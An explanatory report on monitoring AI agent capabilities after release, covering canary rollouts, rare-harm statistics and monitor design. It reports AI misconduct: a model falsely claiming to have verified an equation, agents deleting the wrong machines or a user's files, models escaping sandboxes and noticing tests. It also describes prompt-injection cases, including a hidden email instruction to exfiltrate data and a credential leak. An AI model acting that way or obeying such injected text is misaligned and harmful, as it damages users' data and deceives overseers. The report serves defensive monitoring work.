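# Monitoring a new AI agent capability in the first weeks after release

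## What changes when an AI system can act

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out actions for it, such as clicking a button, running a program, sending an email or deleting a file. A chatbot without that software produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at what it has done. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies keep adding to what their agents can do, and each addition is a new agentic capability. With computer use, for example, the model receives pictures of a screen and controls the mouse and keyboard, so in principle it can use any program that a person can.

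Providers test a capability before they release it and have to monitor it afterwards. They collect signals from real use, such as complaints, blocked actions and sessions flagged by an automated reviewer, and compare them with thresholds set before launch. When a signal reaches its threshold, the provider must take a specific action chosen in advance. Monitoring is difficult in the first weeks because users, websites and attackers are all new to the capability, and the provider has very little data.

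### How an agent works

An AI agent consists of a model, some tools and a loop. A tool is an operation that the surrounding software can perform on request, such as taking a screenshot or running a command. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, and the model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the text so far, and queries the model again with the longer text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that a single user request could lead to hundreds of tool calls. A session is one run on one task, from the request to the last action, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of actions in a session.

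Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use tool*, illustrates a computer-use session with a user asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to save a picture of a cat to their desktop. Claude first requests a screenshot. It works out from the image where the browser icon is, requests a left click there, and requests another screenshot to see the result. It then requests another click, asks for "pictures of cats" to be typed, and requests a further screenshot. This continues until the picture is on the desktop and Claude writes a closing message. The developer's own program performs each action and returns the result, so the model never operates the machine directly. Google describes the same kind of loop for its computer-use model.

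A coding session works the same way, with fewer images. In Bolin's example, the user asks the model to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the code to newcomers. The model requests that a command be run to print the file, reads the contents, makes the edit, and reports that it has added the diagram. The user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the loop starts again with the whole history included.

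Bolin points out that the main output of such a session is often the changed code on the user's machine, and the closing message only signals that the agent has stopped. This matters for monitoring because the message can be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released that July, describes a case in which the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. A reviewer who read only the agent's messages would have approved that session.

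### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's 2026 engineering article *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks by whether they come from the user, the model, or an outsider.

Users can misuse an agent deliberately or carelessly. A person might tell it to register a web domain that resembles a newspaper's and post links to the site across social media. Anthropic anticipated this kind of misuse when it opened computer use to developers in October 2024, shortly before the US elections. *Developing a computer use model* lists registering domains and posting on social media among the activities that Anthropic's systems would nudge Claude away from. A careless user might have the agent run a destructive command without understanding it.

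Sometimes the model does something nobody asked for. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported in November 2026 that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Anthropic is not sure that such accidents will fade as models improve. It argues that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. Its own models have broken out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code, to finish a task.

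The outsider's main method is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user. This is possible because the loop puts whatever a tool returns, such as a web page, an email or a file, into the same running text as the user's request. Providers train their models to give the user's words more weight than a stranger's, but training only makes this behavior likely, and nothing in the loop enforces it.

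Outside researchers reported a good example of prompt injection to OpenAI in 2025. It was an email that looked like routine office correspondence, with a reminder to send role descriptions to HR by Wednesday. Further down were a claim that the recipient's assistant tool had full authorization to process employee profiles and an instruction for the assistant to submit a name and address to a so-called compliance validation system. A person skimming the email would probably miss this. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares the technique with phishing, in which a fake message tricks a person into handing over information. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes it as a long-term problem, much like online scams.

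Telling the sources apart is useful because they need different responses. Banning an account may stop a malicious user, but it does nothing about a careless model, and it punishes the victim of an injection. The sources are not always distinct, however. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions but also asked Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The attack came from outside, but the user gave Claude the instruction, so the classifiers (automated filters that look for suspicious content) had nothing unusual to catch.

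### Why release is a special moment

In tests before release, a provider chooses the tasks and websites, and mostly chooses the attackers too. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, argues that controlled tests cannot account for the variety of real use. The same model can also behave differently when given the same input twice. Some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently elsewhere.

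Testing has, however, become much more realistic. To forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave as a coding agent, OpenAI took records of its employees' real sessions, cut them off partway and let the new model continue. Commands that change something in the outside world couldn't be run again, so another model simulated the replies, using a copy of the code and a store of earlier calls. OpenAI then used a judge model to pick out the real trajectory from each pair of real and simulated ones. The judge picked the simulated one 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. In these replays, the new model also showed very little sign of reasoning about being tested, though it showed considerably more in some artificial tests.

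The forecast was that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, though still at a low rate. Monitoring of employees' use showed a rise similar in size to the forecast. In one session, an employee approved the deletion of three named virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). When the model could not find them, it deleted three others instead and killed the processes running on them.

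OpenAI published all this with the launch. That same month, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, users complained that the model had permanently deleted their files. One of them had given it full access to his computer. So testing had found the kind of fault that users later reported, but it could not show how many customers would grant full access or what they would have on their disks. OpenAI had cautioned that its results were not a direct measure of safety outside the company.

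Attackers are even harder to simulate because they adapt. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When the attacker could adjust and retry up to 100 times, the success rate was 5 to 6%. After release, anyone can make repeated attempts like these.

Closing an agent's session does not restore a lost file or recall a sent email. Baude recovered his notes only because Dropbox, an online storage service, still had them. An injection can also persist if its hidden instructions end up in the agent's saved memory or in a project file, because the agent loads them again every time it starts. Anthropic expects this to become a larger problem as agents carry more from one session to the next.

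Some harm is visible only across several sessions. Suppose an agent registers a domain on Monday, copies the layout of a bank's login page on Tuesday, and on Wednesday drafts a polite email asking customers to confirm their details. A web designer or bank employee might ask for any of these. The fraud is apparent only when the three are viewed together, so OpenAI runs automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations as well as within them. Averages can also hide harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still have a good average.

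The last difficulty is that the provider can see only part of what an agent does. In Anthropic's computer-use tool, the customer's software performs the actions, and for most of them it need only send back a short text such as "OK". Anthropic then knows that a click took place, but it can learn whether the click emptied a folder only if a later screenshot happens to show the folder. Some of OpenAI's customers have chosen terms under which the company does not retain their data. Anthropic also warns that after a successful injection, the log may contain only "a successful, authorized API call", meaning an ordinary request from one program to another. The traffic still contains indirect evidence. In the case of the virtual machines, the user objected and the model admitted that work might be lost, and a monitor could have found both statements in the text.

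### Stages of release and ways to respond

For these reasons, providers seldom open a capability to everyone at once. In a staged rollout, they give access to progressively larger groups of users and decide before each expansion whether to proceed. Employees usually come first. They are easy to question and quick to complain, but they are not typical users. OpenAI's staff, for instance, widely run models at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI suspects is part of why GPT-5.6 Sol overreached. Next comes a small preview for invited customers, then a beta that is open to more of the public and carries a warning that the product is unfinished. At general availability, the provider removes the warning and anyone eligible can use the capability. Some providers add a canary release, in which they compare a small group that has the change with a control group that does not. A rollout can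 also stop partway. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to ship Claude Mythos Preview because it judged that the model could do too much damage.

When something goes wrong, the provider's narrowest response is to warn or ban a single user. It can also block a type of action for everyone. OpenAI scans certain conversations and stops unsafe outputs as the model produces them, and it can update its injection monitors quickly when a new attack appears. Blocking also affects legitimate users. OpenAI acknowledges this about its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, which block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models.

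Narrowing an agent's permissions limits what it can do without shutting it down. It might be able to read a database but not write to it, or edit files but not delete them. Another limit is to require the user's confirmation before a purchase or an email. OpenAI keeps its confirmation rules in the instructions that accompany each session, where it can change them quickly. Confirmations can fail, however. Rabanser and colleagues cite an unauthorized purchase by Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, that bypassed the confirmation step.

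Broader responses affect even people who have seen no problem. The provider can stop expanding access while it investigates. It can roll users back to the earlier version, though this does not undo what the agent has already done. It can also pause access to the capability, or its further rollout, until stated conditions are met, as OpenAI did in 2026 with a model built for long-running work.

Which of these is justified depends on what the provider knew and when. Launches differ too much in product and audience for their raw numbers to compare well, but it is possible to ask the same four questions about each:

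- What did the provider watch?
- What revealed the problem?
- How long did that take?
- What did the provider do about it?

The first two questions can have different answers, since a provider may be watching for one problem when a customer's complaint reveals another. The question about time involves two intervals. The time from the first harmful session to when someone noticed measures how well the monitoring worked, and the time from then until someone acted measures how quickly the organization responded. Public accounts of an incident often give only one of them.

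## Canary releases and the arithmetic of rare harms

Software companies faced a version of this problem long before AI agents. Some faults always get past testing, but a company can control how many customers encounter a fault before someone notices it. The usual method is the canary release, named after the birds that miners took underground because gas overcame them sooner than it overcame people.

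Canary releases work well for faults that appear often and immediately. An agent's worst faults may occur in one session in ten thousand, so a small group of users can go for days without encountering one.

### How the comparison works

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide by the company's reliability engineers, describes how a canary release works. For a limited time, engineers send a small share of live traffic to the new version (the canary) and leave the rest on the old version (the control). They collect the same measurements from both over the same period. If the canary's error rate stays close to the control's, they move more traffic to the new version and compare again. If the canary's error rate is much higher, they pause the release and return the traffic to the old version.

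Suppose a new version fails on 20% of the requests it handles. If the company releases it to everyone, 20% of all requests fail until somebody repairs it. If the new version receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail (20% of 5%). Google assumes that detection and rollback take about as long in both cases, so the whole benefit comes from exposing fewer requests.

The low total makes the problem harder to spot, because a rise of 1% on a graph of the whole service can look like ordinary noise. Engineers have to split the errors by version to see the canary's 20% error rate next to a control that has almost no errors. An AI provider needs the same split, so each complaint, blocked action and flagged session should carry a label showing whether the user had the new capability.

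Google recommends making a canary large enough, and running it long enough, to represent the whole service, but doesn't prescribe a percentage. The canary needs more requests if they are more varied. Performance faults typically appear under heavy load, so a canary that runs only at a quiet hour may miss them. But a team that releases daily can't run each canary for a week, and Google strongly advises against running several at once because their effects mix. It suggests starting with a very small group and checking for obvious signs such as crashes, then moving to a larger group and checking subtler measures. For slow jobs such as video encoding, the canary should last at least as long as one job. The same applies to agents that work on a single task for hours.

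Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guide to a tool for deploying software, recommends at least 50 data points per metric and, as a starting point, three hours of running time. It also recommends comparing the canary with a fresh copy of the old version, started at the same time and given the same amount of traffic, rather than with the existing production system, because a program that has been running for weeks differs from one that has just started, even if the version is the same. For an agent, the corresponding mistake is to compare volunteers in a preview with everyone else, since volunteers are likely to be more adventurous and more technically skilled. A fairer control group would be people who also asked for access but were randomly chosen to receive it later.

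### Choosing what to measure

Google recommends ranking metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and keeping the top few, "perhaps no more than a dozen". For a website, these would probably be failed requests and response times. Processor use is a weaker choice because it can rise without affecting users. Each added metric needs its own definition of acceptable behavior. If the limits are too strict, good releases fail, and if they are too loose, bad ones pass. Operators who see many false failures from noisy metrics start to ignore the canary or turn it off.

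*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes an internal Google system that at the time evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day and returned a simple pass or fail for each. Some users ignored a failure and pushed a broken release anyway, which Davidovič and Beyer attribute largely to mistrust of complex automation. The system also learned what was normal from past releases, so if a team kept retrying a release with a dangerous anomaly, the system would eventually treat the anomaly as normal and stop flagging it.

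An average can hide a serious fault even when the data are good. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, give an example from Netflix, where they worked. A new version of the software can leave the average delay between pressing play and the start of a film unchanged while making a few very long delays more common, which Netflix's engineers consider a severe fault. Their method therefore compares the whole distribution of delays under the old and new versions. Even a well-run comparison can mislead if nobody measures what went wrong, as happened in 2025 when OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had done well in an A/B test (a comparison of two randomly chosen groups).

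### Why a control group matters

Some teams skip the control group, replace the old version completely, and compare the days before the release with the days after. Google considers this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any metric. After a Monday release, for instance, an engineer may be comparing a working day with a weekend.

*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how US researchers tested a monitoring method on two kinds of whooping cough vaccine. Earlier studies had led them to expect more seizures after the whole-cell vaccine, but the data appeared to show more after the acellular one. This happened because recorded seizure rates had strong trends over time, most likely due to improved data collection. An AI provider could easily make the same mistake if it improves its monitor in the second week of a rollout, because the number of flagged sessions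 will rise even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

The canary can affect the control group. Google describes a client whose first request goes to the canary and whose second goes to the control. The canary's reply can change the content of the second request, so a fault in the new version shows up in the old version's figures. Agents that share documents would have the same problem. If one employee's agent has the new capability and writes an error into a spreadsheet, a colleague's agent without the capability may read the spreadsheet and act on the error. Both groups then get worse, and the difference between them stays small. Google therefore recommends checking the figures against absolute limits as well as comparing the two groups.

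### An update sent everywhere at once

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike showed what can happen without a canary release. Its Falcon software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new program code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. It also sent out new threat-detection settings 10 to 12 times a day, but did not regard them as code. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, told a U.S. House subcommittee in September 2024 that these settings had gone "to all customers in one session".

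CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of detection that the company introduced that February. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, partly because the tests and the first live settings had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to look at the missing input. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out settings that required a particular value in that field. Its validation program approved the settings because it also expected 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

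CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the update affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. Withdrawing the update protected computers that came online later but did not fix those that had already crashed. At first, people had to repair these by hand. CrowdStrike introduced an automated method on July 22, and about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by July 29.

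A small canary would almost certainly have exposed this fault, because an affected machine crashed the next time Windows sent the software a certain routine notification. CrowdStrike now releases such settings to a canary group and then to wider and wider rings of customers, waiting at each ring to collect data. Customers can choose to receive updates early, later or not at all. Meyers acknowledged that those who wait go without the latest information on threats. An AI provider faces the same trade-off when it stages a fix for a newly discovered attack.

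CrowdStrike trusted the July settings partly because the four sets it had sent out for the same type of detection in March and April had all worked. But none of those sets had made the software read the 21st input, so their success was no evidence about what would happen when one did. Similarly, ten thousand trouble-free sessions in which an agent had no permission to delete files can't be used to estimate how often it would delete the wrong ones if it had permission.

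### How long a rare harm stays hidden

Google's calculation with the 20% failure rate covers availability, meaning whether requests succeed, and Google notes that the calculation does not cover incidents such as a data leak. A customer can reload a page that fails to load, and a company can decide in advance how many such failures it will accept to learn about a release. Some of an agent's actions, however, are irreversible. Lonkar (2026) acknowledges this in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* as a limit of a proposed scheme for releasing agent updates through canaries.

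Comparison with a control also becomes less useful. Davidovič and Beyer found that relative comparisons behave extremely poorly when a metric is usually zero, as the number of serious harms usually is. For example, a service might run 100,000 agent sessions a day, with 5% on a new version that causes harm in 1 session in 10,000 and the rest on an old version that causes the same harm in 1 in 100,000. The new version's 5,000 sessions would produce an average of 0.5 harmful sessions a day, and the old version's 95,000 would produce 0.95. On about 61% of days, the canary would have no harmful sessions, even though its harm rate is ten times as high.

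When a capability is entirely new, a control group without it cannot suffer the harms that only it can cause. For example, people without computer use cannot lose files to it. A control group can still help with broad measures such as complaints or fraud reports, but for harms specific to the new capability, the provider has to set an absolute limit on the rate it will tolerate. It then needs to know how many sessions it must observe without harm before it has good evidence that the rate is below that limit.

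Suppose the true rate of a harm is p per session, and sessions are independent of one another. The chance that one session is free of harm is 1 − p, and the chance that n sessions are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

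p ≈ 3/n

After n sessions with no harm, the provider can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It therefore takes about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. Such a harm would appear three times on average in that many sessions, which leaves about a 5% chance of seeing none.

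A preview with 1,000 users, the size Anthropic chose when it first put Claude in a browser in 2025, would produce 3,000 sessions a day if each user ran three. It would therefore take ten days to reach the 30,000 sessions. The table compares this preview with a full release of 100,000 sessions a day.

| Rate of harm | Sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time in the preview | Time at full release |
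|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 day | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 2.7 years | 30 days |

A preview of a few weeks can therefore reveal harms that occur in about 1 in 10,000 sessions, but will probably miss those that occur in 1 in 100,000. At full release, a harm with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would still affect about one session a day, or some 30 in the first month. Even if a ten-day preview finds no harm, the true rate could still be just under 1 in 10,000, which would mean nearly ten harmful sessions a day once everybody has access.

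Drug regulators use the rule of three for the same purpose, to limit what a company may conclude when a side effect did not appear in its trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can overstate the frequency of a side effect nobody observed. The 3/n figure is an upper limit, so the real rate may be far lower or zero.

The rule also works only if someone would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. For an agent, thoroughness is the monitor's recall, the share of bad sessions that it flags. With 90% recall, the provider needs about 33,000 sessions (11 days of the preview) instead of 30,000. With 50% recall, it needs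 60,000 (20 days).

Each test can provide an estimate of the probability of harm as well as a yes or no. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each query, even when its actual answer was harmless. Most of the risk often lies in the few queries with the highest probabilities. They took the ten highest probabilities in a small test set, fitted a line relating the size of the highest probabilities to the number of queries, and extended the line to the number of queries expected after release. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

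That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a factor of ten is also the difference between harm rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which may decide whether a launch goes ahead. Repeating whole agent sessions also costs far more than repeating single queries. The method seems best suited to deciding where to focus monitoring in the first days.

### The reviewers' workload

After the full release, there are plenty of sessions, but the bad ones are hard to find. If 1 in 10,000 sessions is bad, the earlier service with 100,000 sessions a day has 10 bad sessions and 99,990 good ones each day. A monitor with 90% recall flags 9 of the 10. If it also flags 1% of the good sessions, that adds about 1,000 false alarms. The reviewers then receive about 1,009 sessions, of which 9 are bad, so the monitor's precision is just under 1%.

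The monitor's precision is low almost entirely because bad sessions are rare, even though its error rates sound good. If 1 session in 100 were bad, the same monitor would flag 900 bad sessions and 990 good ones, so nearly half of its flags would be correct. A team that measures precision on a test set in which half the sessions are bad will therefore greatly overestimate the monitor's precision after launch.

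At five minutes per session, reviewing 1,009 flagged sessions takes 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people. The reviewers would see about 110 false alarms for every real one and would find it hard to stay alert. Improving recall from 90% to 100% would catch one more bad session a day and barely change the workload. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the flagged sessions to about 109 a day, including the same 9 bad ones.

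A provider can also run a second, slower monitor on the sessions the first one flags. If the second has 90% recall and clears 95% of the good sessions it receives, about 58 sessions a day remain, 8 of them bad. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. Two language models given the same transcript may well make the same mistake, and then the second would clear more of the bad sessions than its test results suggest.

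Measuring recall in real use is harder still. On an average day, the monitor leaves one bad session unflagged among roughly 99,000 others. By the rule of three, reviewers sampling unflagged sessions at random would need to read nearly 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one miss. It takes far less work to insert known bad sessions and count how many the monitor catches, but this measures recall only for the kinds of harm someone thought to include.

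### Looking every day without fooling oneself

In the first weeks, a team will naturally check its figures every morning, but ordinary statistical tests don't account for repeated checks. When nothing is wrong, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. If the team runs a separate test on each day's data for thirty days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

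If a team tests all the accumulated data each morning, instead of each day's data separately, the results overlap and the chance of a false alarm is smaller, but still well above 5%. Statisticians call this habit peeking, and Lindon and colleagues found it among developers at Netflix, who ran tests meant for a single use several times during a canary because they wanted to catch faults early. That was a good reason, since waiting for a fixed date would avoid the false alarms but let a serious fault go on harming users in the meantime.

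One simple remedy is to make each test stricter. Running thirty daily tests at about 0.17% each keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%, but it makes each test much less likely to detect a real problem. Sequential tests are a better solution because they are designed for repeated looks. The classic one comes from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that it needs the fewest observations on average of any test between two given rates with the same error probabilities.

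To use Wald's test, the provider chooses two harm rates and two error probabilities before launch. Suppose it will tolerate a harm in 1 session in 100,000 and wants to stop the rollout if the rate is 1 in 10,000. It accepts a 5% chance of stopping at the lower rate and a 10% chance of continuing at the higher rate. The test keeps a running score that shows which of the two rates fits the data better.

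The score starts at zero. A harmful session is ten times as likely under the higher rate, so each one adds ln 10, or about 2.30. A harmless session is very slightly more likely under the lower rate, so each one subtracts about 0.00009. The provider stops the rollout if the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05), which is 2.89, and lets the rollout continue if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), which is −2.25. Between those limits, the provider keeps collecting data.

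With no harmful sessions, the score reaches the lower limit after 2.25/0.00009, or about 25,000 sessions. One harmful session adds 2.30, which is never enough to reach the stopping limit of 2.89. Two add 4.61, which puts the score above the stopping limit unless harmless sessions have subtracted more than 1.72, which takes about 19,000 of them. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Harmful sessions so far | Stop if they all fall within the first | Let the rollout continue if there are no more by |
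|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 25,000 sessions |
| 1 | – | 50,600 sessions |
| 2 | 19,000 sessions | 76,200 sessions |
| 3 | 44,600 sessions | 101,800 sessions |

In the preview with 3,000 sessions a day, two harmful sessions in the first six days would stop the rollout, and 25,000 sessions without harm would clear it during the ninth day. If the true rate of harm is the tolerable one, the chance of seeing no harmful sessions in those 25,000 is about 78%, so an acceptable capability will usually pass as early as possible. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, that chance is still 8%, which makes up most of the 10% chance of a miss that the provider agreed to accept.

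The team can update the score after every session without invalidating the test. A score of 2.89 means that the data are 18 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. If the lower rate is true, the chance that the score ever reaches 2.89 is at most 1 in 18, or 5.6%, however often anyone looks. Because the test can stop early at the lower limit, the chance falls to roughly the 5% the provider chose.

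Wald's test is limited to comparing two rates. If the true rate is 3 in 100,000, the score may drift for a long time and end at either limit. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes a variant for drugs and vaccines that does not require a specific higher rate. At each look, the researchers calculate which elevated rate best fits the data and compare it with no increase. They must calculate the alarm level beforehand from the number of looks and the amount of data they expect at each.

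Staff who respond to alarms don't need to know any of this mathematics. They can use a table like the one in *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the protocol for a trial of a multiple sclerosis treatment. The trial's designers considered a serious adverse event rate of up to 4% acceptable. Two such events among the first 13 to 27 patients raise an alert, as do three among the first 28 to 44, and so on. The designers calculated these thresholds with a different statistical method from Wald's, and did so before the first patient enrolled, when nobody yet had a result to defend. An alert leads the investigators to assess whether to continue, but doesn't stop the trial automatically.

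### Where the arithmetic fails

All these calculations assume that the rate of harm is fixed for a given product. This is often close enough for accidents, but the rate of prompt injection depends on how many people are attacking and how hard they try. Attackers have little to gain from a preview with 1,000 users, so attacks may begin only when the audience is large. Jones and colleagues restricted their misuse forecasts to adversaries who do not adapt, and assumed that queries after release would resemble those in the test. Attackers also learn to avoid monitors. Meyers told the House subcommittee that adversaries have relied increasingly on techniques to evade detection as it has improved. A monitor's recall may therefore decline after launch even if the monitor does not change. A preview without incidents is reasonable evidence about accidents but weak evidence about attacks. Deliberate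 attempts by skilled testers provide much better evidence about attacks.

Sessions from the same user are also not independent. The preview's 30,000 sessions come from only 1,000 people, each with the same computer, files and habits every day. If the agent deletes files only for users who have arranged their folders in an unusual way, thirty sessions from one user amount to little more than one observation, and the rule of three should use the number of users. With 1,000 users and no harm, the upper limit is 3 in 1,000 users, so up to 3,000 people could be harmed in a release to a million. The provider would learn more about this kind of fault by inviting more users for fewer sessions each than by extending the preview for the same people.

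Dependence can also cause false alarms. If one malicious web page harms two users on the same afternoon, Wald's test counts two harmful sessions and stops the rollout, even though they had a single cause that the provider may be able to block within minutes. The mix of sessions can also shift during a rollout, for instance from sessions where the agent reads web pages to sessions where it can edit users' accounts. Hospitals have a similar problem when some doctors treat sicker patients. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes a version of Wald's test that adjusts the score for each patient's predicted risk. An AI provider could similarly adjust for each session's permissions, so that a deletion counts for more when the agent had little occasion to delete anything. But it would first need reliable estimates of those risks, which it is unlikely to have in the first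 weeks.

Finally, people discover and report harm late. A user may not look for a deleted folder until the end of the month. If such damage typically takes a week to discover, then by the tenth day of the preview, only sessions from the first three days have had enough time. The provider therefore has 9,000 informative sessions, not 30,000, and its upper limit is 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. One way to handle this is to count a session as harmless only after a week has passed, though harmful sessions should count as soon as they are known. Wald's test would then clear a harm-free preview on about the sixteenth day.

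Some early reports also turn out to be wrong. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) examines this problem in vaccine monitoring, where doctors revise diagnoses and auditors correct records. One example compares the four weeks after a vaccination with the following eight. If the vaccine is harmless, each adverse event has a one-in-three chance of falling in the first period. If there are four events, all four would fall in that period by chance only 1.2% of the time, so this result is enough to raise an alarm. If one of the four later turns out to belong to the second period, the chance of a result at least that extreme rises to 11%, which is too high to justify the alarm. Silva and Maro propose that researchers decide beforehand how many such corrections they expect and set the alarm level so that an alarm would still be justified after that many.

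With rare harms, correcting a single case can reverse the result. Suppose a rollout stops after two deletions that appear unrequested, and a review then finds that the user had requested the second. The score in Wald's test falls by 2.30, back below the stopping limit. If the provider waits to confirm both cases before stopping, the capability keeps running while staff investigate. The provider can instead pause on the provisional count and resume if the review clears one of the sessions.

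## Claude's computer use, October 2024: looking for misuse nobody had listed

Anthropic released computer use to developers as a public beta on October 22, 2024. A few companies, including Asana and DoorDash, had already begun trying it. The launch announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), describes the tool as "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and encourages developers to begin with low-risk tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop computer tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of the tasks when allowed 15 steps for each and 22% when allowed 50. People complete about 72% of the tasks.

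Anthropic justified the early release on safety grounds. Computer use might worsen the dangers of future, more capable models, so the company preferred to run into problems while the stakes were still low. This argument works only if the company can recognize misuse when it happens, including kinds it did not expect.

### Preparing for known abuses

Before the launch, Anthropic's staff and outside testers looked for ways to abuse the tool, which is known as red-teaming. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the safety document for the new model, lists four: creating accounts in bulk, distributing content in bulk, getting around age checks, and filling in forms abusively. Anthropic considered none of them imminent. Most spam relies on the first two, and the announcement named spam, misinformation and fraud as familiar threats that computer use might make easier.

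Anthropic built classifiers to detect when someone was using the capability and whether harm was occurring. It also gave the model standing instructions and added classifiers that checked users' requests, to prevent abuses it had anticipated, such as creating social media accounts. It monitored requests related to the upcoming US election and steered Claude away from government websites.

All of this depended on a list of harms written in advance. To look for harms missing from the list, Anthropic added a method that Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described in February 2025 in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*.

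### Why a single click looks harmless

The main example is a click farm, which produces fake clicks on advertisements so that advertisers pay for visitors who do not exist. In any one exchange, the user asks Claude to click a button on a website and Claude clicks it. A developer testing a new page would produce the same exchange.

A conventional monitor scores each exchange and counts how many of a user's exchanges score too high. Suppose it flags anything above 0.5, and a request to click a button scores 0.02. A click farm that sends 5,000 such requests has a violation rate of zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would catch the click farm, but it would also flag every developer who tests buttons. The click farm and the developer differ in what they click, how often, and whether they ever do anything with the results, and a score for one exchange captures none of that.

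Classifiers also tend to miss harms they weren't trained to identify. Staff could look for these in the unflagged traffic, but there is far too much of it to read, and most of it is the private business of people who have done nothing wrong.

### Summarizing the summaries

Hierarchical summarization starts with a single interaction, meaning everything the model received in one call and its output. With computer use, an interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the small pieces of text or images that a model processes). A language model condenses it to a few hundred tokens under fixed headings, including what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result. Anthropic keeps the exact instructions for this step secret so that users can't easily write text that produces a misleading summary.

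In the second step, a model receives many of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on that user's activity. Five hundred summaries of 300 tokens each total 150,000 tokens, no more than one long interaction might use. The report breaks down the types of use, analyzes possible harms, and cites interactions as examples. A report on a click farm might show that nearly all of 400 interactions consisted of clicking advertisements on the same three sites. A report on a developer would probably mention a page under construction and some bugs.

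The model also assigns a harm tier, using written definitions and examples of harmful behavior for each tier. It is instructed to flag overtly harmful use even if none of the examples describes it. The tier can apply to a single interaction or to the user's whole pattern of use, and it determines which reports go to human reviewers.

A reviewer first reads the report on the user. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the original interactions that the report cites, plus a random sample of the user's other interactions. The random sample matters because the model chose the citations and may have picked the few that fit its conclusion. If the reviewer confirms a violation, Anthropic warns or bans the user.

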